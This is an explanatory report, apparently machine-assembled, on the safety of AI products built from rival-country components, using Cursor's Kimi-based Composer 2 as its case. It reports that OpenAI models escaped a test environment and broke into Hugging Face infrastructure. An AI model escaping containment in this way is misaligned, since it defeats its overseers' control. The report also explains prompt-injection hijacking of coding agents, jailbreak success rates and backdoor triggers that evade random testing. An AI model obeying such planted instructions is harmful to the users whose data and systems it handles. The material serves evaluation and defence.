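# Assuring the safety of AI systems built from components of rival countries

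## The parts of an AI system and the harm a distrusted supplier could do

Most AI products are built from separately supplied parts, called components. A company that sells a chatbot or a coding tool seldom makes the chips it runs on, often rents someone else's data centre, and may have started from a model that another company trained. A component has a rival origin when its supplier is subject to a government that the user, or the user's government, distrusts. Assuring the safety of such a product means giving reasons, which others can check, for believing that it will not do unacceptable harm in a given use. Engineers have long done this for aircraft and railway signals, whose parts also come from many firms. AI adds the difficulty that some products now contain both American and Chinese components, while each government treats the other's technology as a security risk.

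An American coding assistant might run on American chips in a rented cloud and use a Chinese model that an American firm downloaded and trained further on programming tasks. The assistant reads a customer's source code, proposes changes and, with permission, runs commands. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Anysphere, which owns the Cursor coding platform, among the American companies that use Chinese models in this way.

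### From the chip to the application

A model's weights are the numbers inside it that determine its output for a given input. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) calls a model open-weight when anyone may download, use and modify its weights, and so run it outside the developer's own service. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) defines a base model as the version before anyone adapts it to particular tasks. Adapting it is called fine-tuning, and the result is called a derivative.

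When a programmer asks the assistant to fix a bug, the application gathers the relevant files and sends them with the request to a cloud server. Software there turns the text into numbers, and the chips multiply those numbers by the weights in a very long series of steps. The result comes back as text, which may be an explanation, a changed file, or a command for the application to run. The suppliers involved have very different powers over this process.

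| Layer | What its supplier can see | What it can change | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and their built-in software | Nothing in normal operation | The design before sale; drivers and built-in software at each update | New chips, repairs and updates; chips in service only if the design allows remote control |
| Rented cloud | Potentially everything on its machines, unless the hardware keeps data encrypted during use | Stored files, including the weights, and the software that runs them | The whole service, at once |
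| Base model, downloaded | Nothing | Anything in the weights before release; nothing in copies already downloaded | Later versions, but not the copy in use |
| Fine-tuning | Its own training data and the model's behaviour in tests | The weights again, at each new version | Later versions |
| Application | The customer's requests, code and replies | The model's instructions, tools and permissions, and which model answers | The customer's access |

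Chips matter more than their row suggests because security checks have to start from a root of trust. This is the part of a device, usually a key and some code fixed at manufacture, that the other checks rely on but cannot verify. If the manufacturer built that part badly or dishonestly, a misbehaving chip can pass every later check.

The Chinese developer's influence over the downloaded copy ends at release, but until then it was almost total, and it left little record. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the "data recipe", the account of what went into training. The American firm therefore has the complete weights but only a partial provenance, the record of where a component came from and who has changed it. Fine-tuning doesn't fill this gap, because it adjusts the Chinese developer's weights instead of starting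 afresh, and whatever it leaves unchanged stays in the product.

### Five risks

A backdoor is a hidden function deliberately added to change a component's behaviour or gain access to it later. In a model, it would be a pattern in the weights that has no effect until a particular input or condition triggers it. A vulnerability is an exploitable flaw, whether or not anyone intended it. An inspector who finds a missing password check has found a vulnerability, but needs further evidence about who left it out and why before calling it a backdoor. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, warns that firms building on Chinese models inherit any backdoors those models "might contain". The essay names no released Chinese model in which anyone has found one.

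A model can also be biased or wrong without anyone intending it. One that learned from old code may recommend outdated encryption, wherever its developer lives. Censorship falls between a backdoor and an unintended error. Fedasiuk notes that Beijing requires Chinese models to suppress output that it considers a threat to social stability. Developers comply deliberately, but the requirement is public, so it is not a backdoor, and any side effects on unrelated work such as programming may be unintended.

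Who can access data depends on where it goes and whose laws apply to it. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law obliges companies to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. This power to compel companies is a reason for caution, but it is not evidence that any particular company has handed over data. American cloud companies are likewise subject to American courts and agencies, which matters more to a customer in Indonesia than to one in the United States.

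The clearest recent case of lost supply was American. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two most capable models. According to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, the company switched both off for everyone, three days after launching one of them, because it would not try to sort users by nationality on a shared cloud service. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Access returned on 1 July. Three weeks is a long time for a business whose product depends on one model, because replacing a model can be slow. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) cites an estimate by the delivery company DoorDash that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

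Finally, a third party can compromise a component whose supplier is honest. Most developers download open models from Hugging Face, the largest site for hosting them. By April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had flagged about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models there. Fedasiuk cites this figure as evidence of a poisoned supply chain, but it does not prove one, since suspicious files may be harmless and the count does not separate Chinese models from others. Still, such a site can be breached. In July 2026, as Brookings recounts, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face's own infrastructure. An intruder able to alter files there could tamper with a model passing from an honest Chinese developer to an honest American buyer, and each might blame the other.

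### The online service and the downloaded weights

"Using Chinese AI" can mean different arrangements, though public argument often treats it as one thing. The coding assistant, for example, could come in two versions. One would send every request to the Chinese developer's servers through its application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program calls another. The other would run the downloaded weights in an American cloud.

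Each call to the online service sends the programmer's question, the surrounding code and often the earlier conversation to the model's developer, which can store all of it. According to Fedasiuk, a single request to DeepSeek's V3 model can contain up to 100,000 words. The developer can also replace the model overnight, give one customer different answers from another, or end the service.

The supplier can do none of this when a customer downloads the weights and runs them itself. Two congressional committees investigated American companies' use of Chinese models, and their chairmen want far less of it. Even so, the committees accepted that a company that keeps the models on American servers is much less likely to pass its users' data straight to China, IANS reported. Airbnb, which the committees examined, handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts through a customised version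 of Alibaba's Qwen model on US-based servers. It has no commercial agreement with any Chinese developer and has paid none of them. Companies also commonly buy access from an American host that runs the Chinese weights, in which case the data goes to the host.

After the download, the remaining risk lies in what the weights already contain. The weights cannot open a network connection by themselves, but the software around them acts on what the model writes. If the assistant is allowed to run commands, the model can still write a harmful one that sends code to an outside computer. The user also has to maintain the model, because nobody sends fixes to a copy on a private server.

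Brookings argues that open systems are easier to evaluate because anyone can scrutinise them, whereas only company insiders can examine the inner workings of a closed model. Fedasiuk writes that models with tens of billions of parameters (another word for weights) "cannot be easily inspected for anomalies". Both are right. The American firm can test the exact file it will deploy as often as it likes, without the developer knowing, but it cannot work out what the model will do by reading the file.

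### How widely developers use Chinese models

Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no central source records all use of open models, because anyone can run one on private machines. The available counts are partial and measure different things.

The best-documented count is in *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracks about 1,500 language models. From November 2023 to March 2026 it counted 2.04 billion downloads, of which 1.15 billion (about 56 per cent) were of Chinese models and 723 million were of American ones. The report counts any request to the server for a model's files as a download, and classifies models by where the organisation that released them has its headquarters. Automated software tests that repeatedly fetch the same small model inflate the total. A company that downloads a model once adds only one download, even if it serves millions of customers from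 its own copy.

Lambert and Brand also found that 70 per cent of new derivatives in February 2026 had a Chinese base. They identify the base from a tag on the model's Hugging Face page, so the figure excludes commercial products that are never uploaded there, such as the coding assistant here.

Estimates of Chinese models' share of all downloads differ widely. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41 per cent over the year to March 2026. Meinhardt and colleagues give 17.1 per cent for the year to August 2025, against 15.8 per cent for American developers. Rapid growth explains some of the difference, but differences in the total used to calculate each share may explain more. About half of all downloads on the platform go to models from individuals or groups with no clear national base, and Hugging Face does not state whether it included them in the total when calculating its 41 per cent.

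The newest figures are from Hugging Face's report of 30 November 2026, as covered by the Chinese news portal Phoenix (凤凰网) in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2-5个月* (2026). According to that article, Qwen has more than 170,000 derivatives, and Chinese models hold most of the places among the platform's most popular open models. Alibaba had already claimed over 300,000 derivatives in August, according to Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The definitions probably differ, since Hugging Face counted 113,000 in spring under a narrow definition and over 200,000 under a broad one. The 3 billion downloads in Rai's headline cover six months. Lambert and Brand counted 153.6 million Qwen downloads in February 2026, which would come to about 0.9 billion over six months at the same rate, so either downloads rose very steeply or the larger figure includes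 more kinds of model.

Most downloads are also of models too small to run a serious coding assistant. According to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a summary of Hugging Face's summer report by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, models under a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads among models of known size, and those above 100 billion for 1 per cent. More relevant to the example, the article also reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones.

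OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach hundreds of models, measures traffic in tokens, the word fragments that models process. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held its top five places by weekly tokens, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). ARY News' *Chinese open-source AI models capture nearly 30% of global usage* reports that in 2025 they averaged 13 per cent of tokens there and peaked near 30. Fedasiuk's statement that they reached 30 per cent of "global AI workloads" appears to refer to that peak on OpenRouter alone. Token share can also differ widely from share of spending. Anthropic had about 12 per cent of OpenRouter's tokens and roughly half of the spending, by the analysis that Fortune (2026) cites. Taken together, the counts show that Chinese models are the most common starting point for developers who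 adapt open models, but they are not enough to calculate the Chinese share of all AI use.

### Who distrusts whom

Some Americans worry about Chinese weights, but other parties have worries too. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports that in September 2026 three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, of large-scale "distillation", which means querying American models to train their own on the answers. In this case the supplier distrusts its customers. Chinese authorities have also questioned the safety of American chips. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reports that Beijing is apparently weighing export restrictions on open-weight models, and the House Homeland Security Committee points to new licences under which some large commercial users must negotiate separate terms. A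 buyer in a third country may have reason to doubt both sides, and after June 2026 it could not treat the American supply as the safe default.

### What distrust does to safety evidence

Safety engineers often set out their reasoning as an assurance case: a claim about a system in a given use, an argument for it, the evidence that the argument needs, and the assumptions under which it holds. For the coding assistant, a very small one might run:

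- Claim: in this customer's work, the assistant issues a destructive command without permission in fewer than one task in 1,000.
- Argument: if the true rate were that high or higher, a long random test would almost certainly have shown it.
- Evidence: 3,000 tasks, drawn at random from the customer's real work, with no such command.
- Assumptions: the tested weights are the ones in use, future tasks resemble the tested ones, and the developer has described the model honestly.

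The arithmetic is sound for accidental faults. If the assistant failed at random in one task in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean results would be about 5 per cent (0.999^3,000).

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor triggered by a phrase that appears by chance in one task in ten million. The expected number of triggers in the test is 0.0003, so the assistant passes. Even three million random tasks would probably miss the phrase. The test measures how often the fault occurs when nobody is trying to cause it, but anyone who knows the phrase can put it into a file that the assistant will read, and the failure rate for that task may be close to one.

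Buyers also cannot assume that a distrusted supplier is honest. They ordinarily rely on a supplier's documents for things they cannot test, such as what the training data was, who had access to it, and which faults the developer already knows about. When the supplier is distrusted, each of these statements needs its own evidence. So does a cloud company's statement that it loaded the same weights that were tested. An assurance case for a component of rival origin must therefore either hold even if the supplier is lying or list the supplier's honesty as an assumption, so that the customer can see it and reject it. Sometimes a different argument avoids relying on the supplier's honesty. If the application blocks destructive commands whatever the Chinese developer's model writes, the safety claim depends instead on whether the American firm wrote the block correctly and whether the cloud and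 the chips run it as written.

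## Cursor's undisclosed Chinese base model and the tracing of model origins

Cursor is a real coding assistant of this kind, and for a short time its seller did not disclose to customers that its newest model had a Chinese base. Anysphere, usually called Cursor after its product, launched Composer 2 on 19 March 2026. The launch post called the model "frontier-level" at coding and listed its prices and test scores, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The post credited the improvement to Cursor's first run of continued pretraining, which means training an existing model on much more text or code. A careful reader could have inferred from that phrase that Composer 2 was built on another model, but the post did not name it.

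VentureBeat reports that a developer who posts as Fynn identified Composer 2's base model within hours. Fynn sent Cursor's traffic through a proxy, a program that sits between an application and the internet and shows the data passing between them. One outgoing request contained the model label "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent. The letters "rl" usually stand for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, and it soon did the same for Composer 2.

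The label was weak evidence by itself, since someone at Cursor had typed it and could have typed anything, but the companies' own statements settled the matter. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice-president, confirmed the connection within hours, and the co-founder Aman Sanger said it was "a miss" not to have mentioned it. On 20 March Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, and said it was proud to see Kimi K2.5 "provide the foundation". Who discovered the connection remains in dispute. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) credits Moonshot's employees, but VentureBeat's account is more specific about who found the label and how.

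### What each company supplied

Cursor named its base model before the end of March, in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026). The team says it compared candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, what they knew about programming, and how well they tracked a program's changing state. It also considered how efficiently each model would run. Kimi K2.5 came out ahead. It has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active for any one token.

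Cursor then trained the model in two phases. It first continued pretraining the model on mostly code. It then had the model work through programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and used reinforcement learning to adjust all of the model's weights according to the results. Fireworks AI, which hosts models for others, ran the model during the second phase. Moonshot's statement describes Cursor's access through Fireworks as "part of an authorized commercial partnership".

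A bill of materials is a structured list of the components in a product, with their versions and sources. Cursor's customers had none in March, but the companies' later statements are enough to draw up a rough one:

| Component | Supplier | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for continued pretraining | Nvidia (B300) | Cursor Research Team |
| Servers running the model during reinforcement learning | Fireworks AI, in the United States and Europe | Cursor Research Team; Moonshot confirms Fireworks' role |
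| Starting weights | Moonshot AI (Kimi K2.5) | Both companies |
| Further training | Cursor | Cursor Research Team |
| Application and the tools the model can use | Cursor | Cursor Research Team |

In a post that Dataconomy quotes, Robinson wrote that only about a quarter of the compute (the amount of calculation used in training) spent on the final model came from Moonshot's base. The Decoder reports the remark as a quarter of the "pretraining", which would be a different claim. Either way, the estimate is Cursor's own, and it measures training effort rather than how much the base influenced the final model. Every part of Composer 2 started with parameter values from Moonshot, except for some extra layers that Cursor trained from scratch to speed up the output.

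Test scores also show that Cursor's training changed how the model writes code. On CursorBench, a set of tasks drawn from the work of Cursor's engineers, Kimi K2.5 scored 36.0 and Composer 2 scored 61.3. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2 scored 73.7, but the size of the gain depends on who tested the base model, which scored 65.1 in Cursor's run and 73.0 in Moonshot's. Coding scores cannot show whether Cursor's training also removed habits that Moonshot's training had left elsewhere. Cursor also tested how the model handles vague requests, instructions, interruptions and questions that call for no edits, but none of those tests would reveal a backdoor.

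Even less is public about the years before Cursor's involvement. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists the finished model's weights as available, but records no weights from before Moonshot's final stages of training and no training code. Kimi K2.5 is not a base model in Luong's strict sense of the term, because Moonshot had already adapted it for use. Unless Moonshot privately supplied an earlier version, Cursor inherited that adaptation, including whatever Moonshot had taught the model to refuse or avoid.

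### The licence that asked for a name

Customers might have learned about the base because of Moonshot's licence. The Kimi K2 licence lets anyone use the model commercially, with one extra condition, which Willison (2026) quotes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must "prominently display" the model's name on its user interface. The condition also covers derivatives. A commenter in the discussion thread *Kimi Released Kimi K2.5, Open-Source Visual SOTA-Agentic Model* copied out the K2.5 version, which has the same thresholds and requires the name "Kimi K2.5".

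VentureBeat suggests that Cursor may not have met this condition at launch. The Decoder reports that Cursor had about 50,000 business customers, so it could well have passed the revenue threshold. But there is no good evidence of a breach. Robinson said that Cursor was following the licence, and Moonshot, which would have been the injured party, called the arrangement authorised. A separate agreement between Moonshot and Fireworks could have replaced the public terms.

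The clause is a poor tool for tracing origins. It exempts every product below the thresholds, and the developer can waive it privately, so customers can't tell from a missing label whether a product uses the model. Moonshot has since adopted stricter commercial terms for Kimi K3, released in July 2026. A company that sells access to models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if its group's revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot will then know more about who uses its model, but those companies' customers may still not know that they are using it.

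### Hashes, signatures and lists

Cryptography can answer, with near certainty, the narrow question of whether a model file is identical to the one its developer released. A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same one. If Moonshot publishes the hash of Kimi K2.5, a buyer can download the model from anywhere, calculate the hash of that copy and compare it with the published one.

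A hash is only as trustworthy as the place where the buyer found it, because an intruder who replaces the model on a website can replace the published hash too. Model signing deals with this. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If the secret key is safe and the buyer has the right public key, a valid signature proves who released the file and that nobody has altered it since. Signing would expose tampering by someone who had broken into a hosting site such as Hugging Face, provided the developer kept the secret key elsewhere.

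A valid signature proves that a model file arrived intact, but it doesn't show how the model will behave. A developer who had planted a backdoor could still sign the file. Signing therefore protects a buyer against tampering in transit from an honest supplier. It does much less for a buyer who distrusts the supplier, though it would make it harder for that supplier to deny later that it had released the file.

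A signature also does not survive further training. Once Cursor had adjusted the weights, Composer 2's hash did not resemble Kimi K2.5's, and comparing the two would have suggested that the files were unrelated. Even converting the weights to a more compact number format, without any training, changes the hash. To keep the chain intact, Cursor would have to sign its own statement that it started from the file with one hash and produced the file with the other. The signature would prove that Cursor made the statement, but not that the statement was true. To check it, an outsider would need access to the training records or to both sets of weights.

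A bill of materials collects such statements in one place. A useful one for Composer 2 would give the exact version of Kimi K2.5 and its hash, the data and methods used in the later training, the company that hosts the model, and the date of each change. Automated tools can search these lists, so if researchers found a serious flaw in Kimi K2.5, a bank could learn in minutes which of its products contained the model. Today it might have to write to every vendor and wait for replies.

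A bill of materials records what suppliers declare, so it can be wrong if someone lied or if someone further up the chain never knew the truth. Suppliers may also leave some entries empty for commercial reasons. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same base for its next model, Composer 2.5, and did not disclose the additional training data.

### Inferring descent from the model itself

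When a supplier says nothing, or the buyer doubts what it says, an investigator can look for features the model inherited from another. The quickest check is the tokenizer, the fixed vocabulary and rules by which a model splits text into tokens. Designing one involves thousands of small choices, so two developers working separately are very unlikely to produce the same one. An investigator does not always need the tokenizer file, because many services bill by the token, and the token counts for a few hundred unusual words may be enough to identify the tokenizer. A match does not prove that the model's weights were inherited, because a company can copy another developer's tokenizer file and still train all of its weights from a random start.

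Comparing the weights gives much stronger evidence. Training begins either from random numbers or from an existing model. Two models that began from different random numbers end up with weights that don't correspond in detail, even if they have the same design and learned from similar data. A derivative usually stays close to its parent, because further training makes many small adjustments to values that are already useful. During reinforcement learning, for example, the Cursor Research Team sent its servers only the changes in the weights after each step. For a model of a trillion weights, these changes came to "a handful of gigabytes" once compressed, compared with about 1,000 gigabytes for the full model at one byte per weight.

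A test of whether two models share an origin should compare the large blocks of weights that began as random numbers. Some small groups of weights, such as those that rescale signals between layers, are much weaker evidence. They start at the same value in most models and may change in similar ways during training, so they can look alike in models with no common history. A developer who wanted to hide a model's origin could also reorder or rescale parts of it without changing its answers. A simple comparison would then miss the shared origin, so a good test has to allow for such changes.

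A more basic obstacle is that this test requires the model's weights, and Cursor does not give Composer 2's weights to its customers. Fynn could not have run the test, and neither can a company that buys Cursor for its programmers. Only Cursor and anyone it gives access to the weights can obtain the strongest evidence of descent.

Everyone else has to work from outputs. The investigator gives the same large set of prompts to the suspect model, a possible parent and several unrelated models, then checks whether the suspect agrees with the possible parent more often than the unrelated models do. Shared rare mistakes are stronger evidence than shared correct answers, since good models tend to agree on what is correct. Heavy further training weakens this evidence. Robinson attributed the large difference between Composer 2's results and those of Kimi K2.5 to Cursor's training. He was probably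 right, so a large difference in scores does not rule out that one model was built from the other. The name a model gives when asked is very weak evidence, because a developer can train it to give any name.

Errors also add up when a regulator screens many products. Suppose, for illustration, that an output test catches 90 per cent of true derivatives and wrongly flags 5 per cent of unrelated models. The regulator applies it to 1,000 products, of which 100 descend from a particular Chinese model. The test flags 90 of those and 45 of the other 900, so a third of the flagged products are unrelated to the model, and it misses ten derivatives. A positive result from such a test would be a good reason to ask a company for its training records, but too weak to justify a fine.

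The tests also leave open how much a seller may borrow and still call a model its own. Composer 2 combines Moonshot's starting weights, Cursor's training and a few layers that Cursor built from scratch, so "Cursor's model" and "a Chinese model" are both incomplete descriptions. Other companies face the same difficulty more openly. Sarvam, which has official backing to build a national model for India, began reselling DeepSeek, and its buyers know which model they are getting. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) describes the criticism that followed.

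### Descent through training data

A model can also inherit from another through distillation, which means learning from the other model's answers. The new model has its own tokenizer and weights, so comparing these with the original's shows no link. Its answers may resemble the original's, but that may be because it was trained on the public web, which now contains a great deal of text written by AI models.

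The National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI made the American accusations of September 2026 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies describe distillation as the core of these companies' method. The companies allegedly got around American restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations" and premium subscriptions shared by whole teams of developers.

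The advisory alleges that Moonshot used data from OpenAI's GPT-4o to train Kimi K2, and data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It makes no specific claim about Kimi K2.5, the model between them, on which Composer 2 is based. If the allegation about K2 is true, and if K2.5 kept what K2 had learned, then Cursor trained Composer 2 from a Chinese model that had itself learned from the answers of another American company's model.

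The agencies name particular models and skills, and they can draw on intelligence and on the American companies' records of who sent which questions. Such records are good evidence that someone collected the answers, but weaker evidence of what that person did with them, and weaker still of how much the answers contributed to a finished model. The advisory also gets dates wrong in at least one place. It says that DeepSeek distilled a list of models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025 and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August, so the list as written cannot be right for R1, though the agencies may have had later versions of V3 in mind.

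China's government had rejected a similar accusation from the White House in April 2026, five months before the advisory. PBS reported that the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it groundless and a smear on the achievements of China's AI industry. His reply does not address the specific charges against the six companies.

In the advisory, the agencies recommend that American developers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation, so that the stolen answers are less useful. If this works, some Chinese models will become slightly worse in ways that are hard to notice, and American companies that build on them will inherit the defects. An investigator who found such a defect might blame the Chinese developer. Distillation can also make it less reliable to check one model with another, because two models that learned from the same teacher may share its mistakes, a form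 of common-cause failure.

### What Congress found and proposed

The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of their joint investigation on 20 November 2026. Their first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, and that much of this use is "hard to track". According to the foreword, this is because someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. The chairmen compare this with the Huawei equipment that American telephone companies had to remove from their networks, although engineers can physically locate such equipment.

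Even a company that cooperates may have trouble giving a full account of the Chinese models it uses. DoorDash told the committees that it had deployed 25 Chinese model families in a "non-trivial" way, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). It counted a family only if running it had cost at least $5,000, so the total leaves out cheaper uses. DoorDash paid the developers nothing, so records of payments to them would not have shown that it used their models. IANS says more generally that spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

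The committees present the three companies as illustrations, so their report supports the claim that hidden use exists but does not estimate how common it is. Composer 2 is the clearest example of concealment from customers. Airbnb and DoorDash used Chinese models in their own operations, and it is less clear that either sold a model under another name.

A bill of materials would have to record what each later developer had done as well as where the weights came from, because a buyer couldn't tell from the origin alone how a derivative would behave. The committees cite an assessment of the newest open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. The model originally refused about 95 per cent of harmful requests, but after modifications costing an estimated $4,400, it refused between 3 and 6 per cent. Both versions would have the same origin in a bill of materials.

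The committees made twelve recommendations, one group of which is headed "Know What Is Running". According to Smalley, the proposals include a standard for recording model origins, an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Others would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. These bans depend on records of where models come from, since an agency cannot exclude a model it does not know it has.

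A mandatory bill of materials would probably have prevented the Composer 2 episode, because Cursor knew what its base model was, sold the product to identifiable customers and admitted the model's origin as soon as someone asked. The requirement would be less effective against a small firm that downloads a derivative model from an anonymous account, because the firm has no contract with the account's owner and can declare only what the owner chose to write on the download page. An ancestor model that contributed only training data would be even harder to list, because Moonshot would first have to admit to what the American agencies allege.

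Constantin reports that Cursor has told the committees it "plans to explore" phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. It has made no decision and set no timetable. SpaceX, which completed its purchase of Cursor in August, did not respond to questions about the plan. Changing the base model would be expensive because Cursor made its improvements by adjusting Moonshot's weights, and it would probably have to repeat most of that training on a new model. Robinson estimates that the training was three-quarters of the work.

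## Tests of Chinese models for insecure code and hijacking

A company that knows where its base model came from still has to find out how the model behaves. The obvious way is to give the model many tasks and count the bad answers. Since 2025, American government evaluators and several security firms have tested Chinese models, concentrating on two faults that matter in a coding assistant: writing insecure code and obeying instructions that an outsider has hidden in the material it reads.

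The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), evaluates Chinese models for the US government. The White House's AI Action Plan gave it this job in 2025. The plan called for an assessment of rivals' AI systems "including the possibility of backdoors and other malicious behavior", as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive.

### Hijacking and jailbreaks

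An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, and an attacker can hijack one by placing instructions in something it will read. For example, a coding assistant fixing a bug might open a file in which an outsider has written an instruction to send the company's passwords elsewhere. The model receives the programmer's request and the file's contents as one stream of text, and it may follow the outsider's instruction. To measure this, evaluators give the agent an ordinary job in a simulated workplace, put a malicious instruction into the data it will read, and record whether the agent carries it out. CAISI has used AgentDojo, a public test from ETH Zurich with simulated settings for office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack.

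CAISI published its first results on Chinese models in September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models (R1, the later R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, CAISI ran the weights itself, so the results apply to a downloaded copy and not necessarily to DeepSeek's online service.

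NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three, were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. A buyer can't work out from the ratio alone how often an attack works, because it could mean 12 per cent against 1 per cent, or 60 per cent against 5 per cent.

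The next detailed results were much better for the Chinese model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model that Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, released in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks with four malicious tasks, hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each combination of task and hiding place, it chose the attack that worked best in preliminary trials and tested it on new scenarios. None of the chosen attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. CAISI also used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, with only one malicious task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models.

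CAISI's results for two Chinese models, R1-0528 and GLM-5.2, differ widely, so a buyer can infer little about a model's vulnerability to hijacking from its country of origin. Results for one version also may not hold for the next. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in tests by the security firm Irregular.

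American models can be hijacked too. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against every model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse did not hold. The attacker in all these tests is a third party who needs no help from the model's developer, so a high hijacking rate is evidence that a model is vulnerable but not evidence about its developer's loyalty.

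A jailbreak is wording that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. Unlike in a hijacking, the attacker is the user. Under one common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American reference models. In 2026 CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, first without a jailbreak and then with whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on it. The model refused most of the requests both times, and the best jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

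GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that required it to build working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. CAISI attributes this to the lack of openly malicious wording in the requests. A joint assessment by the British and American institutes (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting such work either.

In the GLM-5.2 report's security tests, CAISI compared the models as a customer would get them, leaving the American companies' extra safety filters on and adding none to the Chinese models. This is fair for a buyer choosing between an American online service and a downloaded Chinese model, but part of the difference in results may come from the filters. Jailbreak results also matter less to a bank whose own programmers use a coding assistant than to a company that offers a chatbot to the public. Anyone who holds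 a model's weights can remove its refusals altogether, as the congressional committees' $4,400 example showed.

### Developers' scores and the missing backdoor tests

Capability tests matter for trust because outsiders can use them to check a supplier's claims about its product. By DeepSeek's own figures, its V4 Pro model was level with American models about two months old. CAISI (2026) found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found the larger gaps on tests that DeepSeek had left out of its report, some of which are not public. DeepSeek had not necessarily misreported anything, since a supplier can publish accurate scores and still give a flattering picture by choosing which ones to publish.

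None of CAISI's published findings on these models mentions a test for backdoors, although the Action Plan had raised the possibility of them. NIST's account of the DeepSeek evaluation covers performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption. The GLM-5.2 report adds much more detail about hijacking and refusals, the Kimi K3 assessment covers cyberattacks, and the DeepSeek V4 Pro assessment covers capability and cost. CAISI may have tested for backdoors and kept the results secret, but a buyer can't treat the published reports as evidence that it tested and found none.

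A buyer in a third country may also hesitate to rely on an evaluator that belongs to one of the rival governments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the DeepSeek findings as clear proof that "American AI dominates". The mixed verdict on GLM-5.2 suggests that CAISI also publishes results that don't support that message. But HijackEval, the test it used for GLM-5.2, is private, so although developers can't train their models to pass it, Z.ai or a foreign buyer can't repeat the measurement.

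### From censorship to insecure code

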